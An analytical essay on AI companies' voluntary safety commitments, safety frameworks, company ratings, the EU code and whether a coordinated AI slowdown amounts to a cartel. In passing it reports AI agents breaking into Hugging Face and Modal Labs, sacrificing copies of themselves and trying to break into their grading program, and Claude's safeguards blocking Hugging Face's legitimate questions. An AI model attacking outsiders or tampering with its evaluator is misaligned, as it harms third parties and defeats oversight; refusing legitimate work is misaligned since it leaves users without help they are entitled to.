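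The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eight companies scored nothing for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such rewards work only if people know about them.

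The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. Palantir accounts for the difference, because the researchers list it among 11 companies with no points but give it full marks in their detailed scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise to protect its weights, because that promise didn't include publishing how it does so. A company with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

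The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and pictures, overstates compliance because companies whose models produced neither automatically received all four points. Those four points are worth 13% of the total, the same as Apple's overall score. Apple did have such models and received none of the four points.

Some companies judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers took the promise to mean sharing more than was already public, so they gave Meta no credit for those publications under information sharing. Nobody had the authority to decide which reading was right.

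### Why the scores do not show that membership works

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later.

These two findings overlap almost entirely, since all six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. So signing early may have had little to do with the high scores, though one company is not much evidence.

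The gap between members and other companies could easily come from which kinds of companies join. The Forum is for companies that build frontier models, and those companies have more reason to test for dangers such as help with bioweapons and more to publish when they do. Most members are also very large and have plenty of staff to write reports. Size alone does not produce a good score, since Apple is larger still and scored worst. But Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Some of the later signatories hardly trained models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights made little sense for them.

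Membership also counted directly towards the score. Seven companies received a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Forum. That point is worth about 3 percentage points, so it explains only a little of the 34-point gap.

The Forum may still have improved its members' conduct. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments. Testing whether membership improved conduct would require scores from before and after a company joined, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. Amazon and Meta would be the best cases to study, because they joined the Forum ten months after making the White House promises. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had changed because of it.

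### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. In an early survey after the summit, METR found detailed frameworks from only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 of the 20 signatories as having published one, though xAI's was still a draft. Nvidia published its framework later that year, bringing the total to 12.

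In December 2025 METR reported that 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not yet published the safety frameworks they had promised. It listed IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted IBM and Samsung, and concluded that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to keep their promise, including all three Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework.

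The increase from three frameworks to 11 in less than a year is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores. Many companies that had no framework when they made the promise had one soon after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, have published none. The signatories might have written frameworks anyway to prepare for the AI Act, but the Act's duties began six months after the Seoul deadline. The commitments probably at least hastened the work, although publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep.

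Mistral seems to have faced no serious consequences for missing the deadline, since it was able to join another collective commitment in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised shutdown mechanisms for AI. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the new promise lacked effective enforcement. The organisers could have asked Mistral to publish its overdue framework before joining.

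### What the frameworks commit companies to do

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a group that works on managing AI's risks. They used 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%, while Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting provisions that others already had.

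The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers also assessed documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

Vague wording was a common weakness. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot predict what they would do or prove that they broke their word. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could become less careful without any of them breaching its framework. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

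xAI's framework shows how a threshold can disappear. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's draft set specific limits on what its models could do. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits in hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. A draft is not a firm promise, so xAI could argue that it had broken none. It has less of an excuse for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, because it had committed to sharing such results.

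California's SB 53 has since given the frameworks some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

The companies best placed to keep the strongest Seoul promise, not to build or release a model with intolerable risks, have also retreated from it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a durable replacement. The four companies may not have breached the Seoul text, since it allows changes that a company explains.

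### Company ratings in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of what companies do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is 0. Comparing the grades with the companies' signatures shows how poor a guide the signatures can be:

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | Grade |
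|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, framework published | Signed | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed, framework published | Signed | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, framework published | Signed | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed, framework published | Refused | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Signed, no framework | No public position | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No public position | D- (0.87) |
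| xAI | Signed, framework published | Safety chapter only | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No public position | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | Signed | F (0.33) |

Mistral signed both commitments but ranked last, below Meta, which refused the EU code and ranked fourth. A customer choosing between them by signatures alone would have picked the company with the worse grade. The three top-graded companies signed everything, but they already had the most developed safety work.

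Mistral disputes the result, telling AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less evidence about it than about Meta, which did. It may have safety procedures that the public cannot see, since the EU code requires companies with the most advanced models to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Mistral could get credit for such procedures by publishing them, as it promised to do in Seoul.

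The index also reflects its makers' views. One indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, though a careful company might reasonably decline to do so. Other indicators are whether a company signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, so the grades partly depend on the signatures. Mistral's last place is more striking as a result, because its signatures should have raised its grade.

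Ratings can disagree when they measure different things. SaferAI put Meta's framework ahead of Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios and later monitoring in more detail. The Future of Life Institute, which also looked at research, testing and governance, put Google DeepMind well ahead. Ratings like SaferAI's are more useful to legislators who want to know what a company has promised, and ratings like the Institute's to those who want to know how it behaves.

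### Three answers to the EU code

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the EU code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. All the large developers that signed at the start were still listed, but at least one small company from an earlier version of the list, Accexible, was not.

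A company can sign in full without being enthusiastic. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. A company may also sign simply because its lawyers think signing is the easiest way to comply with the Act.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accepted that part of the code promoted safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It must show by other means that it obeys the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A partial signature reveals more about a company's objections than a full one does, because the company has to separate what it accepts from what it rejects. It doesn't show that the company will do well at the part it accepts. A year later,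 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the company had fallen from fourth place to seventh.

Meta refused to sign the whole code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He was objecting to the code as a way of complying with the Act, which still binds Meta. If he was right, signatories took on duties that the legislature never imposed, and a company could refuse them without caring any less about safety.

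xAI's choice makes Meta's refusal harder to explain by copyright alone. Meta could also have signed the safety chapter and rejected the rest, so it must have objected to that chapter too, or to signing any part of the code. Kaplan's argument about legal scope could cover the safety chapter, and lawyers can test it by comparing that chapter with the Act clause by clause.

Meta accepted three commitments that no regulator enforced and refused the one backed by a regulator, the EU code of practice. A critic could read this as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that observers expected signatories to face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines, so Meta could expect more scrutiny and larger fines by refusing.

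Meta's other conduct is mixed. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it has not filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme for disclosing safety practices. But it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking, and published a more detailed safety framework after refusing the code. The refusal therefore seems to be weak evidence about how carefully Meta builds AI, and somewhat better evidence that it dislikes this form of EU supervision.

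### What signing or refusing has cost

So far, the clearest consequences of signing are only expected. The Commission says that signatories benefit from "increased trust" from regulators and others, but that is a prediction by the body that wants companies to sign. Showing that signing reduces fines would require comparing similar violations by a signatory and a non-signatory. The AI Office has had little time to produce such a comparison, since under the original timetable it could not enforce the rules even on new models until August 2026.

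Signing also carried a political risk. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal may therefore have pleased officials in Washington and annoyed those in Brussels, but no measurable reward or punishment from either is publicly known.

No effect on customers or investors has been measured either, and one would be hard to detect. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so few of its customers choose it for its record on AI safety. A drop in its share price on the day of the refusal would be difficult to interpret, because investors might have feared larger fines in Europe while welcoming lower compliance costs.

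Press reports on the first signatories named Meta as the company that had declined to sign. The refusal drew less attention by July 2026. AFP's report on the new ratings mentioned Meta's rise to fourth place but not its refusal, and gave far more space to Mistral, which had signed and ranked last.

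## Safety coalitions read as cartels or as substitutes for law

When AI companies promise restraint together, they can all slow down at once and save money without losing customers to one another. Their promise can also cover so much of the industry that legislators see no need for a law. No company could achieve either alone. Critics suspect AI coalitions of both aims, though the two would lead companies to treat legislation very differently.

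Competitors that agree to limit what they sell form a cartel. A cartel's main problems are members who cheat and outsiders who ignore the limit, and a law can deal with both. Cartel members may therefore welcome a law that restrains the whole industry or keeps newcomers out. Companies that make a pledge in order to avoid a law would instead publish it while a bill was close to passing, cite it as a reason to vote against the bill, and lose interest in the pledge once the bill had failed.

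A coalition's request for binding rules is therefore good evidence that it isn't trying to avoid them, but hardly any evidence that it isn't a cartel. The rules it asks for also matter, because companies can back a weak law to stop a strict one.

### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development to give society time to prepare.

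A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

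*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from the first day, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another 267 people withheld their names, perhaps because they thought signing could hurt their careers.

The letter is very weak evidence of a cartel, because the signatories were individuals who did not agree on any limit and asked a government to act. OpenAI's response, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was even vaguer, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

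Amodei's September essay was much more specific. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He considered regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down. But because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps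 to pace AI development*.

Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant that no company would fall behind the others, but critics can use the phrase against him because a cartel offers its members the same assurance.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support within two days, but for different things. Altman agreed on pacing and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and named no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei was also worried about what happens inside the companies,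 so Musk's version left out a large part of the plan.

In late November Amodei published his outline for a law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarised its first provisions. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or testers licensed by those agencies would examine the model. The government could block training as well as release. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz quotes his statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

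A company that made its promises in order to avoid a law would probably not publish such a plan. The leaked draft bill, which had weaker requirements, is a reason to keep watching Anthropic's lobbyists. But the published plan would also restrain Anthropic's rivals, so it is not evidence against the charge that the leading companies want a cartel.

### Could the leaders slow down alone?

David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. In a post that Townhall (2026) quoted at length, he told them to "go ahead". He claimed that their two companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and that their lead was growing. If their unreleased models scared them, he wrote, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and he would support them. He said that making a slowdown conditional on their preferred regulation would look like blackmail, and that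 if they did not slow down, people would know they had only wanted regulatory capture.

Whether Sacks is right depends on what a company loses by slowing down alone. Suppose that companies A and B must each choose between slowing and racing, and that the outcomes are worth these invented amounts to them:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

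Both companies would rather slow together than race together. But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and they both end up with 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would race until an agreement or a law bound its rival, so asking for one would not be evidence of a hidden aim.

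The same table also describes a cartel, because it doesn't show why slowing together is worth more than racing together. The reason could be a lower chance of disaster or more money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the companies are losing money on training and want to spend less without "hungrier competitors" overtaking them.

Sacks assumed that a company frightened enough to warn the public must be frightened enough to stop. To test this, let f be the harm that a company expects from its own racing and could avoid by slowing down. Subtracting f from its payoff whenever it races gives:

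if B slows, A slows when 3 > 4 − f, so when f > 1

if B races, A slows when 0 > 2 − f, so when f > 2

| Harm the company could avoid (f) | What it does | What it needs before it will slow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Races whatever its rival does | A binding agreement or a law |
| Between 1 and 2 | Slows if its rival does | Proof that its rival is slowing |
| Above 2 | Slows whatever its rival does | Nothing |

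Sacks's conclusion holds only in the bottom row. Amodei thought AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, but that doesn't by itself put him in that row, because f counts only the harm that Anthropic could prevent by holding back. If OpenAI would build equally dangerous agents a month later, Anthropic's restraint would prevent very little of that harm, so f could be small even if Amodei thought the total danger was enormous.

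The middle row may describe the leading companies best. It resembles a case in a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in Aditya Sinha's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. In that case, two rivals would both prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. Outside evaluators could give such companies the reliable information they need about each other, without any agreement on speed.

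Sacks's point about the duopoly is partly right, because a lead over everybody else makes it less risky for Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down together. If the next companies are four months behind, as the columnist Erick Erickson estimated for open-weight models, both leaders could lose several weeks with little risk of being caught. But that lead doesn't protect the two from each other. In the spring, OpenAI needed only about a month to produce a second model that could finish the British government's simulated network attack. A company with a lead that short could lose it by stopping alone for six weeks.

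So each company could withstand a short slowdown of its own, but perhaps not a long one. Short slowdowns would also let each see whether the other followed, without any agreement between them. Both companies have since taken small steps of this kind. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Sacks had promised that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but in December he was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

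Sacks also argued that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. Sinha answered that OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders, not its customers. A customer whose task gets done may not care that an agent harmed someone else's computers along the way. Lawsuits can make a company pay for such harm, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

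Near the end of his post, Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Agreements of that kind worry antitrust lawyers because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts automatically condemn agreements between competitors that fix prices or merely restrict output, however good the motive. When a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Judges could treat a pact to slow AI as a restriction on output, since customers would get worse models than competition would have given them.

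Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The US Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The consumers' lawyers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. The consumers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so the public could not judge the companies' sincerity from a verdict in the consumers' favor.

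Musk's reply doesn't look much like an acceptance, since he expected research to continue at the same speed. But holding the exchange in public may not protect the companies. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a public call with analysts to suggest how Valassis and its only rival could end a price war.

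Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The consumers' lawyers cite this as evidence that he knew the plan was risky. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. Asking for permission can therefore make a company look suspect, though going ahead without it risks a lawsuit.

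The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A cartel would want both, because regulation can keep new competitors out and an exemption can let existing companies stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under such an exemption. He has a commercial interest too, because Cohere competes with them.

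Ferguson's worry has a precedent. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that the government let companies coordinate through trade associations. The American Conservative notes that his plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, a federal agency that approved such coordination.

Still, a request for a waiver is weak evidence of a cartel. The consumers are seeking three times their losses, and a sincere company facing that risk would want legal protection too. Companies planning to collude in secret would also be foolish to draw the FTC's attention first.

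*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If Anthropic was one of them, it was asking for more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described. By contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, publicly said the company needed no waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (*OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Asianet Newsable).

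Lehane is probably right about talks that concern only dangers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought genuine cooperation on safety needed no antitrust exemption. The division's current head offered to meet any company with a concern. Under guidance from 2014, companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed similar protection for sharing information about AI escaping control and about cyber and biological threats.

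None of this clearly covers an agreement on speed. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown should get special treatment. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan before companies carry it out. The companies could already use this procedure. A company that asked for a broad exemption would deserve more suspicion if it had not first submitted a specific plan for review.

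### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

An agreement on speed could include terms that a sincere company would accept easily but that would undermine a cartel, the simplest being a ban on discussing prices, customers and product plans. Mondaq's legal advice is to define the cooperation narrowly and let each company keep making its own commercial decisions. Holland & Knight adds that a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court from a promise to slow down together. Joint investment would be much safer legally, but it would give up the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants.

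Outside verification is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because cartels also need to verify that their members comply. The American Conservative points out that American railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. Evaluators inside AI companies could help a cartel in the same way by catching any member that trained faster than agreed. They would be less useful to a cartel if they told a government and the public whether each company had met its safety conditions, and kept each company's plans from its competitors.

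An agreement on speed would need insiders, however, because a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Sinha compares such an agreement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

Under government oversight, officials rather than the companies would set the limit and decide when to change it. A cartel could accept this only if it controlled the officials, which brings back the problem of regulatory capture. Publishing the reasons for each limit would help outsiders notice if officials were approving whatever the companies wanted.

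Open entry matters because high profits attract competitors. According to an archived post in The Code, apparently written by Amodei in August, Anthropic would prefer to slow only the very best models and not restrain companies that are catching up. A cartel would not usually want its rivals to catch up, but if the rivals had no realistic chance of doing so, leaving them unrestrained would do the leaders little harm. Sacks suspects that the leaders also want their chosen evaluators to police weaker competitors. Legislators could settle this by stating in the law which companies it covers.

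Too much restraint can also hurt the public. After the July attack, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse it because the model's safeguards blocked the company's questions. Hugging Face instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The American Conservative. A pact that held back such models might have left Hugging Face without help.

An end date would also help distinguish a safety slowdown from a cartel. The slowdown has a goal that companies can reach, such as fixing a known weakness in how they train models, whereas a cartel's members want to keep their profits indefinitely. The agreement could lapse unless a government found that the danger remained, so the companies would have to keep proving that the slowdown was needed.

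Observers can learn most from what companies do with the time and money they save. Amodei wrote that the stakes were "too high for pacing to be an empty exercise". Companies that trained fewer large models and moved the computing power to safety research would be doing what he proposed. The critics would have a strong case if companies instead spent less overall and raised their prices.

### Are the evaluators independent?

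All of this depends on evaluators the public can trust. Amodei named METR as an example, and Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative alleged that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Townhall added that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for much of the work on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic.

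The social ties and shared research centre that METR discloses support part of the charge. But METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and credits for running them. It also has ties beyond Anthropic, since its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

These are ties of friendship, outlook and perhaps donors, so METR's staff would not lose their salaries if they annoyed Anthropic. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a much more direct reason to please Anthropic than METR does.

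METR's record shows no clear favouritism towards Anthropic. Its investigation of the July attack embarrassed OpenAI by describing agents that sacrificed copies of themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Holland & Knight reports that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. METR has also criticised Anthropic's safety evidence and revealed how much the company had sped up.

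METR's record is weaker evidence of how it would treat companies whose staff it doesn't know socially. A researcher may trust an explanation from a former colleague and doubt the same explanation from a stranger at Meta, without meaning to be unfair. Sacks's complaint is therefore more serious as a complaint about METR policing Anthropic's competitors than about METR's reports on Anthropic.

There is good evidence that how evaluators are chosen and paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited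 then polluted less.

A law could do the same for AI by having a regulator choose each company's evaluator and pay it from a fee on the whole industry. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models and many of their experts have worked at the AI companies. But it would at least stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. Amodei's November plan goes some way towards this by having government agencies license outside testers.

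Evaluators also need enough access. Mowshowitz praised the companies for letting evaluators in but wrote that they had not provided the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with no ties to anyone would face the same limits on access.

### Do pledges weaken support for a law?

Companies can prevent a law without lobbying against it if their promises persuade people that the problem is under control. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, who often demand environmental rules. They described voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm, and measured how much each group still wanted the government to act.

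Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups. This is striking among activists and officials, who should know better than most voters how little such programmes may achieve. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so a company that wants to avoid a law has a reason to recruit its competitors, even if the promise is weak. The public may lose out if it accepts a small voluntary improvement in place of a larger compulsory one.

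The White House accord of September 2026 is the AI commitment that most resembles these programmes. The companies signed it while senators from both parties were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Trump said the industry would police itself, and when reporters asked why the rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Whatever the companies intended, Trump presented the accord as a reason not to regulate.

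The signatories' intentions probably differed. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang signed, although Sinha reports that Meta and Nvidia had helped stop a proposed self-regulator in August. For them, the accord may have been an acceptable alternative to something stricter. Amodei also signed, but two months later he cited the accord to support steps he wanted Congress to make compulsory. OpenAI's position was between these two. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI supported the framework proposed by Obernolte and Trahan, which would override state laws on frontier safety, and was open to the senators' bill.

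The 2019 experiments do not show what happens when companies make a promise and ask for a law at the same time. People might take the request as a sign that the promise is not enough, which would cancel the effect. Or they might remember the promise, feel reassured and ignore the request. American support for government control of AI was still very high in October, after the accord, but might have been higher without it.

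Researchers could test whether the accord reduces support for a law by showing some people the accord alone, others the accord with a signatory's call for legislation, and others neither. If the accord reduced support even when a signatory called for a law, a company that sincerely wanted regulation would weaken the case for it with each promise. The company could limit the damage by committing to specific rules as a stopgap until Congress made them law, and by objecting publicly whenever a politician or another signatory cited its promise as a reason to vote against a bill.
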